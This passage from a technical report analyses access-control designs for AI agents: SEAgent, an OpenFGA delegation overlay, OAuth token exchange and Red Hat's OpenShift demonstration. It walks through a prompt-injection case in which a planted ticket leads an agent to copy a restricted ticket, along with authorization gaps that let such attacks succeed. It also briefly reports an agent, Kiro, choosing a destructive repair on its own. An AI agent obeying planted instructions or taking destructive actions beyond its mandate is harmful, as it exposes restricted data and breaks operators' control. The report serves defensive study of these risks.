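This remedy is weak because some jobs require both parts of the dangerous combination. An agent that merges duplicate tickets has to read what many employees wrote and then edit their tickets. Isolating it would leave the attack possible, since the attack doesn't require another agent. AppOmni acknowledges that separate teams don't eliminate the risk and only confine the damage to what the agents on the team can do. Separation also removes some of the convenience for which the company bought the feature, because an agent that gets stuck can no longer get help from agents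 outside its team.

### Tracking where an instruction came from

The other remedy is to give the policy engine the information it lacked. Surapani and colleagues say it would need two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The other records where content came from and where it can flow. They say an access decision should use both, because the first graph shows what authority is available and the second shows whether the text behind a request should be allowed to use it. For the restricted ticket, the first graph leads back to the administrator and the second to the author of the planted ticket.

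Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of this kind, SEAgent, in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets rules that ordinary users and programs can't override. Ji and colleagues prefer fixed rules to a model meant to recognize malicious text, since attackers can learn to fool the model. ServiceNow's detector, Now Assist Guardian, runs on a small language model.

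Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by reference to the user's request. For a request *q*, let *T*(*q*) be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An action *a* is an escalation if

*a* ∉ *T*(*q*)

This fits the Now Assist case well. The administrator asked for one ticket to be processed, so reading another, restricted ticket was an escalation even though the administrator had permission to read it. Ji and colleagues recognize that nobody can usually write down *T*(*q*) in advance, so SEAgent looks for risky routes from a source of information to an action instead of trying to compute *T*(*q*).

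SEAgent does this by keeping a graph of each round of work, adding a link whenever an agent calls a tool, receives a result or messages another agent. Every tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how trustworthy and private its output is. Agents and document databases have simpler labels. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the route that led to it against a list of policies, each of which can allow the action, deny it or refer it to the user. One policy denies moderately or highly sensitive changes when unfiltered external information appears earlier on the route. Another stops unverified agents from using sensitive tools, either directly or by asking a trusted agent to use them.

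SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's working context after each round. Clearing only the graph would let an agent read a malicious instruction in one round and follow it in the next, after the record of its source was gone. A separate memory component restores earlier material that the next request needs, along with the record of its source.

#### What the tests found

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that do office, banking and travel tasks, injected instructions succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also blocked every attack in InjecAgent, another benchmark, where success rates against the unprotected agent ranged from 7% to 46% for instructions hidden in tool results and reached 80% for some attacks through poisoned documents.

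The rate of zero is limited evidence because Ji and colleagues wrote policies for the same kinds of attack that they tested. One policy covers sending private data by email, which is how InjecAgent's data thefts work. The results show that the policies work when the labels are right and the policies cover the attack's route. SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches, so an attacker who knows the policies would look for a route they don't cover.

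The evidence is weakest for confused deputies, which matter most here. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them and used a single worked example, in which a malicious search agent asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the request because the search agent carried an "unfiltered" label. The researchers also ran a larger test with teams of agents on travel and mortgage tasks, but they kept the policies off because a language model was simulating the tools. That test measured speed and task success, but not how often the policies would interrupt legitimate cooperation between agents.

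SEAgent rarely interrupted single agents. It wrongly blocked only two tasks from the API-Bank benchmark, both of which looked something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this, but since anyone can edit Wikipedia, that would also let a planted instruction through. The memory component also lowered overall accuracy from 72.97% for the unprotected agent to 68.29%, and accuracy on tasks with two tools from 74.39% to 50%.

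#### What SEAgent would need to stop Costello's attack

SEAgent's assumptions only partly fit Now Assist. They are that tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them to, so they don't cover an agent that chooses a destructive repair on its own, as Kiro reportedly did. SEAgent also needs someone to label everything correctly. In the experiments, a language model proposed the labels and people checked them.

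Both of Costello's agents came from ServiceNow, so a company would probably label them as trusted, and the policy against unverified agents would not apply. The policy on external information might not apply either, because tickets sit in the company's own database and an administrator might label the tool that reads them as local. If the administrator labelled that tool as external and unfiltered, the policy would stop the copying, provided that ticket updates counted as at least moderately sensitive. But it would also stop an agent from reading a ticket and then correcting its category, which is a normal part of the job. SEAgent's rules can depend on the details of a tool call, so a company could allow changes to the category and forbid changes to the description, but it would have to write exceptions like this for each task.

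The underlying problem is that SEAgent labels tools, so every ticket that arrives through the same tool has the same label, whether a contractor or the head of security wrote it. Under a more precise rule, an agent that had read one ticket could open another only if both the administrator and the first ticket's author were allowed to read it. This would have stopped Costello's attack at the restricted ticket and still let the agent categorize the one it had been given. But the rule becomes stricter with every ticket the agent reads. If an administrator asked the agent to find a pattern across tickets from twenty employees, it would soon be able to open only what all twenty were allowed to see.

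## Adding agents to a relationship graph: the OpenFGA delegation design

The agents in the Now Assist case had no authority of their own and ran with the roles of whoever started them. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose giving each agent its own identity. They built their design on OpenFGA, an open-source policy engine for relationship-based access control (ReBAC), which stores every delegation as a relationship. When an agent requests a file, the engine checks whether a person who may open that file has passed that authority to the agent, directly or through other agents.

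### From roles to relationships

Carrie Gates coined the term ReBAC in a 2007 paper for an IEEE workshop on Web 2.0 security. Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, quotes her call for access control "based on interpersonal relationships". Social networks had begun to work this way, for example by letting people share a photo album with friends of friends.

Fong defines a role as a property of one person, such as "Dana is a payroll clerk", and a relationship as a connection between two people, such as "Dana manages Marek". Some designers had stretched RBAC to cover relationships by creating roles such as manager(john), for whoever manages John, but Fong regards such a role as merely an encoding of a relationship. Roles can be combined with *and*, *or* and *not*, but in few other ways. Relationships can also be chained, so that joining "friend of" to itself gives "friend of a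 friend". Someone who opens an album to friends of friends lets each friend decide who else gets in, which Fong calls delegation of trust. The agent design relies on the same kind of chain.

Relationships can also depend on context. In Fong's example, a physician may treat a patient in one medical case but only advise in another, and should have different access in each. Fong arranges contexts in a tree, and a request in one context uses the relationships recorded there and in the contexts above it. Ibrahim and Li's scopes, described below, form a similar tree.

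### How the engine checks a request

Fong's model records relationships between people. Google's Zanzibar, which OpenFGA is modelled on, also records relationships between people and objects, and between objects. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system makes access decisions for hundreds of Google services, including Calendar, Drive and YouTube.

The basic record is the relation tuple, written `object#relation@user`. The user part can also be a userset, meaning everyone who has a certain relation to a certain object. Three tuples are enough to describe Dana's access to the March payroll file.

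| Tuple | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `team:payroll#member@dana` | Dana is a member of the payroll team |
| `folder:payroll#viewer@team:payroll#member` | Every member of the payroll team is a viewer of the payroll folder |
| `file:march#parent@folder:payroll` | The March file is in the payroll folder |

No tuple names Dana as a viewer of the March file. A rewrite rule, which the company writes once for all files, derives that relation from other tuples. A rule can use the tuples stored for an object, another relation to the same object (every editor is also a viewer) or a relation to a linked object (every viewer of the folder is also a viewer of the file). It can combine the resulting sets by union, intersection or exclusion. With exclusion, a company could give access to the payroll team except members on leave, or to people but not agents.

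Suppose the company's rule is

viewers of a file = direct viewers ∪ editors ∪ viewers of the parent folder

To decide whether Dana may view the March file, the engine searches the graph:

1. It looks for a tuple that names Dana as a direct viewer of the file and finds none.
2. It looks for her among the file's editors and finds nothing there either.
3. It follows the parent tuple to the payroll folder and starts a new check, on whether Dana is a viewer of the folder.
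4. It finds that the folder's viewers are the members of the payroll team, and checks whether Dana is a member.
5. It finds the tuple that makes her one, so the answer to every check in the chain is yes.

Pang and colleagues call this "pointer chasing". Zanzibar searches the branches at the same time and cancels the remaining searches once one settles the answer. Groups that are deeply nested or contain many subgroups slow the search, so Google built a separate index for them.

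In the general model, the tuples form a graph whose nodes are principals and objects. Let Users(*o*, *r*) be the set of principals to whom the tuples and rules give relation *r* to object *o*. Then

Check(*u*, *r*, *o*) is true ⟺ *u* ∈ Users(*o*, *r*)

OpenFGA extends this model by letting a tuple carry a condition, such as an expiry time. The engine ignores the tuple when the condition is not met. Ibrahim and Li use these conditions to limit delegations.

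### Agents, sessions and scopes

Ibrahim and Li leave a company's rules for people in place and add three types of node: agents, sessions (running instances of an agent), and scopes (areas of work such as a department or a project).

| Type | Relation | What a tuple records |
|---|---|---|
| User | delegatee | An agent that may act for this person |
| Agent | delegatee | Another agent to which this one has passed authority |
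| Session | actor | The agent running in the session |
| Scope | holder | A session that is active in the scope |
| Scope | parent | The wider scope that contains this one |
| Folder | viewer | A person who may view the folder |
| Folder | in_scope | The scope to which the folder belongs |

From these tuples the engine derives two sets of agents for each folder. One contains the agents in scope, meaning those with a session in the folder's scope or in a wider scope that contains it. An agent with a session covering the whole organization is therefore in scope for an engineering folder, but an agent with a session only in engineering is not in scope for the payroll folder. The other set contains every agent that the engine can reach by starting from a person who may view the folder and following delegatee tuples, through any number of agents. The rule for viewing is

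may view = people who may view ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents reachable by delegation)

The part before the union sign is the company's original rule. Ibrahim and Li call the addition an overlay because it can extend any permission in an existing model without changing which staff have it. A company that already has rules for documents and code repositories would not have to write a second set for agents.

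The paper applies the rule to a small example, to which we have added times of day to make the expiry easier to follow. At 10:00, bob delegates to agent1 for one hour. The system creates a session, s1, with agent1 as its actor and places it in the scope org/eng. A folder, folder1, belongs to the same scope and has bob as a viewer.

At 10:20, agent1 sends a request to view folder1. The engine starts from the folder's scope and finds that s1 is active there with agent1 as its actor, so agent1 is in scope. It then starts from the folder's viewers, finds bob and follows his delegation to agent1, which has not expired. Since agent1 is in both sets, the engine allows the request.

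At 11:00, the condition on bob's delegation fails. The tuple is still in the database, but the engine ignores it, so the second set no longer contains agent1 and the next request fails. Nobody has to delete the tuple. Access also ends early if someone takes s1 out of org/eng or if bob loses access to folder1. An access token would carry the same limits as fixed text, and Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents cannot adapt after it is issued.

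### Six kinds of delegation

Ibrahim and Li borrow their idea of delegation from contract law, where a delegator passes a duty to a delegate, who must perform it for a third party, the obligee. They distinguish six kinds of delegation, which a company can combine.

| Kind | Example | How the design represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | agent1 may do anything bob may do | A delegatee tuple with no condition |
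| Scoped | agent1 may edit proposals but not budgets | Scopes, with finer limits left to the policy's designer |
| Conditional | agent1 may read bob's mail only on the company network | A condition on the tuple |
| Depth-bounded | agent1 may pass the work on once, but no further | A separate relation for each permitted step |
| Temporal | agent1 may act for one hour | A condition that compares the time |
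| Group | agent1 may act if two of three managers agree | A trusted component verifies the approvals before the delegation takes effect |

Under full delegation, which Ibrahim and Li equate with impersonation, agent1 has the same permissions as bob, but the engine still receives agent1's name, so their actions can be distinguished in a log. Group delegation needs logic outside the rules because the rules can combine sets but cannot count. Conditions have to use values from a source the company trusts, since an agent that could report its own network location could satisfy any condition about location.

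The scoped kind is the least developed. Ibrahim and Li argue that listing every action an agent might take is impractical, and that limiting which resources it can reach is easier. Such limits work well for reading but protect less against a destructive repair like the one Kiro reportedly chose, where the agent was working on the right environment but picked the wrong operation.

The same weakness affects Ibrahim and Li's defence against prompt injection. In their example, a developer, alice, delegates to a planning agent, which passes document reading to an agent called DocReader and code changes to another called Copilot. A design document contains a planted instruction to push the repository's contents to production. Ibrahim and Li say that DocReader could not comply, because it holds only a delegation for reading.

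The delegatee relation in the published schema does not record which permission it passes on. If alice can edit the repository, and the repository belongs to a scope where DocReader has a session, DocReader gains edit access through the same chain that gives it view access. To prevent this, someone has to add a condition to DocReader's delegation or put documents and code in separate scopes. The design can support either.

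Costello's attack on Now Assist would also pass the authorization checks if the administrator had delegated to both agents and the two tickets shared a scope, because the graph does not include the author of the planted text. Putting restricted tickets in a separate scope would help, as long as the administrator's session did not cover that scope.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Ibrahim and Li prove that the overlay leaves the access of every existing principal unchanged. They also prove a soundness theorem about agents. Whenever the engine allows an agent *a* to use a permission on an object *o*, there is at least one person *u* such that

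- *u* has that permission on *o* under the company's original rules,
- a chain of currently valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*, and
- *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*.

The engine therefore refuses an agent once no person meets all of these conditions, so an agent can never get access that no person has.

The proofs assume that the company's existing model meets six conditions. The new names must not clash with old ones, and the rules must not refer to each other in endless loops. Delegation chains must start only from people, and only from people who have the permission in question. If agents inherit a permission from a parent folder, people must inherit it too. Agents must also be separate from all existing principals.

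The condition about who starts a chain is easy to break by accident. The paper's appendix gives a template for building chains that combines the agents of a file's viewers, owners and editors. This is correct for viewing, since all three groups may view the file. But copying the template unchanged for editing would let an agent edit a file that the person it acts for can only read. The theorem would then not apply, because its assumptions would be false.

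Keeping agents separate from existing principals matters more in this report's other cases. The engine treats an agent that uses bob's SSH key or browser session as bob, so it checks neither scope nor delegation. The design provably leaves bob's own access unchanged, so an agent impersonating him gets all of it. To benefit from the design, a company must therefore keep agents from using people's credentials, which the engine cannot enforce.

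The theorem also cannot show that the tuples are true. In Ibrahim and Li's proposed architecture, a component called the relations writer verifies tokens and events and turns them into tuples. Anyone who can get it to accept a false token or event can create a delegation that bob never made. Other components must intercept each action and check it with the engine before it runs, so an agent that can reach a file without being intercepted can bypass the rule.

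### What the overlay costs

Ibrahim and Li measured the overlay's overhead by generating synthetic data for 13 scenarios, eight based on Google Drive and five on Slack, and running each on OpenFGA with and without the overlay. The largest scenario had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 tuples. They used one ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory and no special tuning.

| Scenario | Tuples with the overlay | Median check time, relative to baseline | Mean check time, relative to baseline |
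|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Drive | 150 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Largest Drive | 786,300 | 1.30 | 2.20 |
| Smallest Slack | 120 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Largest Slack | 386,700 | 1.22 | 2.16 |

In all 13 scenarios, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, 1.00 to 1.32 times as long as the baseline. Writing a new delegation and session took a median of 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds, so few users would notice either delay.

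The median check time rose by 30% but the mean more than doubled, which indicates that a minority of checks became much slower. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge these slow checks but don't report how slow the worst ones were. In Google's figures for a week of live traffic on Zanzibar, the median for most checks peaked at about 3 milliseconds, but the slowest one in a thousand took 93 milliseconds or more. At that rate, an agent that makes a thousand checks during a task would encounter about one that slow, on average.

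The comparison also doesn't isolate the time it takes to check an agent. The baseline runs checked only people, while the overlay runs mixed checks on people and agents, and a fifth of their operations were writes. If checks on agents are slower, a median over the mixture would largely hide the difference. The delegation chains were also short, with at most three agents. The results suggest that the design is practical for an ordinary company, but they don't show how it would perform with long chains or real patterns of use.

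### A second user

In both of Ibrahim and Li's worked examples, one person delegates to the agent. They don't consider what happens when two people use the same agent, but the published rules determine the result.

Carol also works in engineering. She has files of her own in org/eng but cannot view folder1. At 10:30, while bob's delegation is still valid, she delegates to agent1 as well. The system opens a session for her, s2, in org/eng, and she asks agent1 to summarize a design document in folder1. The graph now contains these tuples, in plain words:

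| Tuple | Does the check on folder1 use it? |
|---|---|
| bob is a viewer of folder1 | Yes |
| folder1 is in scope org/eng | Yes |
| bob has delegated to agent1 until 11:00 | Yes |
| carol has delegated to agent1 | No |
| agent1 is the actor in session s2 | Yes |
| session s2 is active in org/eng | Yes |

The engine checks whether agent1 may view folder1. Carol's session, s2, puts agent1 in scope, and Bob's delegation makes it reachable from a viewer. The check doesn't use Carol's delegation. The request succeeds, and Carol gets a summary of a document she isn't allowed to open. This could happen even after Bob's session had ended, because s2 satisfies the scope requirement without it.

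The rest of the paper doesn't close this gap. In both the main text and the appendix, a session records its actor, which must be an agent, and has no relation to a person. The queries, which take the form Check(agent, can_view, resource), don't name a person either. The theorem still holds, since bob may view the folder, a valid chain leads from bob to agent1, and agent1 has a session in the right scope. The third condition doesn't refer to the person, so the delegation can come from bob and the session from Carol.

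Ibrahim and Li seem to have intended a stricter rule than the published one. They describe a session as an agent "acting under a specific delegation" and say that the resource must lie within the scope of the delegation itself. They also say the model should explain why an agent may act on a resource on behalf of a particular user. But the published rule is satisfied by any user whose authority would justify the request, even if a different user made it.

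Unlike the attacker in the Now Assist case, Carol needs no planted text or other trick, and she may not know that she lacks access to folder1. The record would also be misleading. Ibrahim and Li want agents' actions to be traceable to the person who delegated them, and following the chain that justified this request would lead an investigator to bob.

A company could reduce the risk with narrower scopes, since Carol's session would not help if folder1 had a scope she could not enter. But the company would then have to match its scopes to each person's permissions, and the overlay was meant partly to avoid that duplication.

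### Two ways to repair it

The simpler fix is to create a separate agent identity for each person. Bob would delegate to agent1-bob and Carol to agent1-carol, even if both agents ran the same software. No chain would connect a viewer of folder1 to agent1-carol, so the engine would deny Carol's request under the existing rules. The log would also record whose agent had acted.

This works only if every agent in the chain has a separate identity for each person. If agent1-bob and agent1-carol both pass work to one shared DocReader, the engine finds a path from bob to DocReader, so Carol's request succeeds there. With 1,000 employees and five agents, this requires 5,000 identities. The relations writer must also prevent Carol from delegating to agent1-bob. The two copies of agent1 must not share memory, because anything agent1-bob has stored from folder1 could reach Carol without another check.

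The other repair is to keep one identity for the agent and name the person in every query. It isn't enough to check that Carol and agent1 may each view a file. On a file that both bob and Carol may view, agent1 would pass on the strength of bob's delegation, even if Carol's had expired. Nor is it enough to find any session in the right scope, since bob might have opened it. The engine should allow the request only if

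- Carol may view the file,
- a valid chain of delegations leads from Carol to agent1, and
- the session is Carol's, agent1 is its actor and its scope covers the file.

This is permission intersection with the same person in every condition. It requires a new relation that connects each session to a person, and more work for each request. If a request needed three sequential checks of 7 milliseconds each, they would take 21 milliseconds. The engine also needs reliable evidence that Carol, not Bob, is behind the request, which a token identifying both the person and the agent could provide.

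Giving an agent a separate identity for each user suits a personal assistant, which already has its own settings and memory for each user. Naming the person in the query suits a shared service that a large staff uses in many short sessions. It is also more robust, because the engine would refuse a request that didn't identify the person, whereas a mistake in assigning identities could go unnoticed.

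### When an agent answers to a group

Both repairs assume that one person receives the result. South describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salaries, but most members of the channel are not. If someone asks the agent about pay, it can read the figures using the officer's permissions and post them to the whole channel. Naming the officer in the query would not prevent this, because the officer is allowed to see the figures.

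Here the agent should use only what every member of the channel may see. Ibrahim and Li's schema cannot express this rule because it records who delegates but not who receives the answer. A ReBAC rule can use exclusion to define the set of channel members who may not view a file, and the agent should use the file only if that set is empty. An ordinary check tests one named principal, so the engine could check the members one at a time or list the whole set. Zanzibar has a separate operation, Expand, that returns the people and groups with access to an object, which would help with the listing.

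A correct access decision may become wrong when someone new joins. If the agent posts a figure that all twelve current members may see, a thirteenth who joins tomorrow can scroll back and read it, even if they aren't allowed to see it. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared by several people, and that finer-grained access rules can help but are complicated to implement.

### Whether relationship graphs suit delegation at run time

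Ibrahim and Li add agents without changing how the engine works. Krti Tallam of Kamiwaza AI has argued in two papers that relationship graphs like theirs need a supplement. The papers also share much of their reasoning, so they amount to one position.

Tallam (2026) notes in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that Zanzibar and its descendants were designed for people who use fixed resources. According to the paper, these systems do not natively handle agents that make chains of access decisions on their own, delegation from one agent to another, results that combine several sources, or permissions that change during a task.

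The overlay answers part of this list. It makes agents principals and follows delegations from one to the next. What it lacks is a general way to narrow authority at each step, known as attenuation. Ibrahim and Li leave that to the policy's designer and name it as future work. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, makes it the basis of the supplement. In this second paper, the principal is the whole chain, and its authority is the intersection of what each member holds. For example:

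alice {view, edit, delete} ∩ planner {view, edit} ∩ DocReader {view} = {view}

A planted instruction to change the repository would fail under this rule without a special condition or a separate scope.

Tallam would keep a system like Zanzibar to establish what each person may do and add a layer that evaluates the delegation chain when the agent acts. The paper criticizes existing engines for reducing a chain to one member, usually the most recent caller. The query Check(agent, can_view, resource) does this by checking only the agent's access, so Carol can use the agent to view a resource she can't view herself. If the principal were "Carol, through agent1", its authority could not exceed Carol's, and the engine would deny the request.

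Tallam has the better argument on this point, but not much evidence yet. Tallam argues informally for the design's guarantees, while Ibrahim and Li give proofs. Tallam tested the core of a policy engine, which decided requests in a few microseconds, and left a trial with working agents to later research.

Tallam also says that Zanzibar-style systems excel on "relatively static relationship graphs". Google's figures support this. During one week in December 2018, Zanzibar's checks peaked at 4.2 million a second and its writes at 25,000, or 168 checks for each write. Delegations that agents create and drop during a task would produce many more writes. Ibrahim and Li tested OpenFGA with four checks for each write, and it handled the load. But they ran the test on a single computer. Zanzibar copies its data around the world, and Pang and colleagues report that writes are its slowest operation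 because servers in different places must coordinate. The benchmark therefore resolves the objection for a company that runs its own engine, but not for a global service.

Speed also matters when someone withdraws a delegation. To answer quickly, Zanzibar often checks a request against a slightly old copy of the graph. Pang and colleagues designed it so that this never exposes new content under old permissions. When someone changes a document, Zanzibar issues a timestamp for the new version, and later checks on that version must use a copy of the graph at least as recent. But an agent whose delegation has just ended could still read older content for a moment. If the copy were eight seconds old and the agent opened 20 files a second, it could open another 160 files, compared with one or two for a person.

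Expiry times have a similar problem on a larger scale. At 20 files a second, an agent could make 72,000 reads during bob's one-hour delegation. Tallam cites work by Parakhin showing that a limit on the number of operations bounds the damage however fast the agent works, whereas a time limit does not. OpenFGA could test such a limit as a condition, but another component would have to keep the count, which changes with every request.

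All of these designs have a harder time controlling results that combine several sources. Suppose a company lets managers see each team's headcount and total salary, but not what any individual earns. An agent that combines the two figures for a team of one gets that person's salary, even though every check on every object was correct.

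## Naming both person and agent in a token: the OpenShift demonstration

Suppose Dana's AI payroll assistant deletes the March file, and an investigator later checks the file server's log to find out what happened. The identity recorded in the log depends on which credential the assistant presented.

| Arrangement | Log entry | What the investigator can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
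| Impersonation | 14:02, delete March file, user: dana | A client with Dana's credential deleted the file | Whether it was Dana, her assistant or a thief |
| Delegation | 14:02, delete March file, user: dana, actor: payroll-assistant | A client with the assistant's credential deleted the file under Dana's authority | Whether Dana wanted the file deleted |
| Own identity | 14:02, delete March file, user: payroll-assistant | A client with the assistant's credential deleted the file under the assistant's own permissions | Who started the assistant, and for what purpose |

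The impersonation entry is bad for Dana as well as for the company. She can truthfully say that she never touched the file, but a clerk who had deleted it herself could say the same, and the log would look identical. The log lacks non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that whoever performed an action can't credibly deny it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that agents running commands under a user's account undermine non-repudiation. It is especially important for financial transactions and the sharing of health records.

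South, in the OpenID Foundation's white paper, calls the result a "black hole for accountability and forensics". Under the proposed remedy, the component that intercepts each request reads both identities from the credential and logs them, along with the specific instance of the agent. The instance matters because a company may run forty copies of the payroll assistant, and the delegation entry above doesn't show which one deleted the file.

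### Access tokens and scopes

To produce the delegation entry, the assistant needs a credential that names both the person and the assistant. An SSH key can't do this, but an OAuth access token can. An authorization server issues the token, and the client presents it to a service with each request. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed sets of named statements called claims. The subject claim, written `sub`, usually identifies the person. Other claims give the issuer, the intended service and the expiry time.

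The `scope` claim lists what the token permits, in terms that each service defines. A file server might define `files.read` and `files.delete`. If the assistant's token has only `files.read`, the server won't let the assistant delete files, even though Dana can. Scopes tend to be coarse, though, and `files.read` could cover every file Dana can open.

A single request can also ask for more access than the assistant needs. Jones and colleagues specify that a request for several scopes at several services covers every combination of scope and service. Suppose the assistant needs to read files in an archive and delete drafts on the payroll server. If it asks for both scopes at both services in one request, it also requests permission to delete files from the archive.

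A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief with a copy of the assistant's token would leave the same log entry as the assistant. NIST recommends tokens with narrow scopes that work at only one service. It also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a protocol that ties a token to a key that the client must prove it has. In September, NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

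### Exchanging one token for another

Dana already has a token from logging in, and it permits both reading and deleting. Token exchange lets the assistant turn it into a narrower token that names them both:

1. The assistant sends the authorization server Dana's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It asks for a new token for the payroll file server with the scope `files.read`.
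2. The authorization server validates both tokens. Dana's may include a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for her, and the server can use this to decide whether to accept the assistant.
3. The authorization server issues the new token.
4. The assistant presents the new token to the file server, which checks it and decides whether to allow the request.

The new token contains these claims:

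| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | dana | The person the assistant represents |
| `act` | payroll-assistant | The current actor |
| `aud` | payroll file server | The service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | files.read | What the token permits |
| `exp` | one minute from now | When the token expires |

With this token, the assistant could not have deleted the March file. If the scope had included deletion, the file server could at least have recorded the names of both the person and the assistant.

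The standard permits this result but doesn't guarantee it. Jones and colleagues make the actor token optional, and a developer who omits it can get only an impersonation token, which names Dana but not the agent. Even when the request includes both tokens, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. A company that says it supports token exchange may therefore still have logs full of impersonation entries.

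The exchange also doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If Dana's original token is revoked, the assistant's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on. (When an engine stores delegations as graph relations, it can simply stop following one.)

### When one agent calls another

If the payroll assistant passes part of the job to a reporting agent, the reporting agent makes its own exchange. Dana remains the subject, the reporting agent becomes the current actor, and the payroll assistant moves into a second actor claim nested inside the first. Each further exchange moves the earlier actors one level deeper, so the innermost actor is the earliest.

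Jones and colleagues write that a service making an access decision "MUST only consider the token's top-level claims" and the current actor. Earlier actors in this history are "informational only". The payroll assistant can therefore appear in the file server's log, but the file server can't refuse the request on the grounds that the payroll assistant lacks permission.

Access can narrow along the chain only when the authorization server issues a new token. The server can give the reporting agent a smaller scope than the payroll assistant had, but the standard leaves that decision to the server's policy.

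### Red Hat's permission intersection

In May 2026 Red Hat described a demonstration of delegation on OpenShift, its platform for running software in containers. The rule is

effective permissions = user's departments ∩ agent's capabilities

The demonstration has three users, four agents and five documents. Engineering, Finance, Admin and HR each have one document, and the fifth is public. (The users include a Bob and a Carol, unrelated to those in the OpenFGA example.) Red Hat works through Bob's use of an agent called summarizer-tech. Applying the same rule to every pair, and assuming that the public document stays open to everyone, gives the number of documents each user can reach:

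| User | Directly | Through summarizer-hr (HR) | Through summarizer-tech (Finance, Engineering) | Through reviewer-ops (Engineering, Admin) | Through reviewer-general (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (Engineering, Finance) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Bob (Finance, Admin) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Carol (HR) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On his own, Bob can open the financial report, the admin policies and the public summary. When he delegates to summarizer-tech, the intersection is

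{Finance, Admin} ∩ {Finance, Engineering} = {Finance}

He loses the admin policies and is left with two documents. He doesn't gain the engineering roadmap, because the agent's access to Engineering can't add to his own. The policy engine enforces this limit, so the limit doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

In five of the twelve pairs, however, the agent can reach everything the user can. Delegating to summarizer-tech doesn't reduce Alice's access, and delegating to reviewer-general doesn't reduce anyone's. An attacker who misled the agent in one of these pairs could reach as many documents as under impersonation, although the log could identify the agent. The protection depends on someone giving each agent narrow capabilities, which is the same work that narrow roles require.

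Access by department is also too coarse to prevent the deletion at 14:02. A summarizer only needs to read the financial report, but department access also lets it delete the report unless the company intersects the permitted operations as well.

In the demonstration, the infrastructure around the agents, rather than the agents themselves, holds tokens and checks permissions, so injected text can't make an agent reveal a token or change the names in it. Developers can also use any agent software without rewriting its security logic. The same program can run as summarizer-hr in one place and summarizer-tech in another, with different capabilities in each.

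The policy engine denies every agent request that has no user behind it. This prevents an agent from acting without anyone answerable for it, but it also rules out jobs that run under their own identity, such as a nightly check of payroll totals. To run such a job, a company would have to attach someone's name to it, perhaps the administrator who scheduled it. The log would then record a delegation from a person who may not have been working when the job ran.

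A request can also lose its attribution before it reaches the data. Red Hat notes that databases and storage services each expect their own kind of credential, so something must translate the token. South describes a gateway that exchanges a detailed agent token for a simple API key that an older service accepts. The older service receives only the key, so an investigator would have to find the matching request in the gateway's log to learn that it came from Bob and summarizer-tech.

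### Two differences from the standard

Red Hat says its tokens follow the pattern of the token exchange standard, but its samples arrange the names differently. For a chain in which Alice delegates to summarizer-tech, which delegates to reviewer-ops, the two layouts are:

| Claim | Standard layout | Red Hat's sample |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | alice | reviewer-ops |
| `act` | reviewer-ops | summarizer-tech |
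| `act` nested inside `act` | summarizer-tech | alice |

In the standard layout, Alice remains the subject however long the chain gets. Red Hat instead makes the newest agent the subject at each step and nests everyone else inside it. A service that followed the standard would read a one-step Red Hat token as Alice acting for summarizer-tech and log the two roles in reverse. A search of that log for actions with Alice as the subject would find none of her agents' work.

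Red Hat's policy also intersects the permissions of everyone in the chain, whereas under the standard, a service ignores earlier actors. To see how the two differences interact, suppose Bob delegates to summarizer-tech, which delegates to reviewer-ops, and each service intersects the permissions of every party it considers.

| How the service decides | Whose permissions it intersects | Result | Restricted document Bob's request can reach |
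|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat's policy | Bob, summarizer-tech, reviewer-ops | None | None |
| Standard rule, standard layout | Bob, reviewer-ops | Admin | Admin policies |
| Standard rule, Red Hat's layout | reviewer-ops, summarizer-tech | Engineering | Engineering roadmap |

The last row is the dangerous one because Bob is now the earliest actor, so a service that follows the standard ignores his permissions and gives his agents a document he can't open himself. The demonstration avoids this because its policy engine checks the whole chain, but it could happen if the company sent these tokens to a supplier's service that followed the standard.

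With the standard layout, Bob loses Admin access when he delegates to summarizer-tech but regains it when summarizer-tech calls reviewer-ops. Whole-chain intersection prevents this, which is the main argument for Red Hat's policy and for the similar rule that Tallam proposes.

A company can narrow permissions as Red Hat does while following the standard. The authorization server would intersect permissions at each exchange and write the result in the new token's scope. Bob's token for summarizer-tech would cover only Finance. If reviewer-ops asked to exchange it, the server would refuse because the token and reviewer-ops have no permissions in common. The final service would need to read only the top-level claims, as the standard requires. If the tokens also used a standard layout, other companies' services could interpret them correctly.

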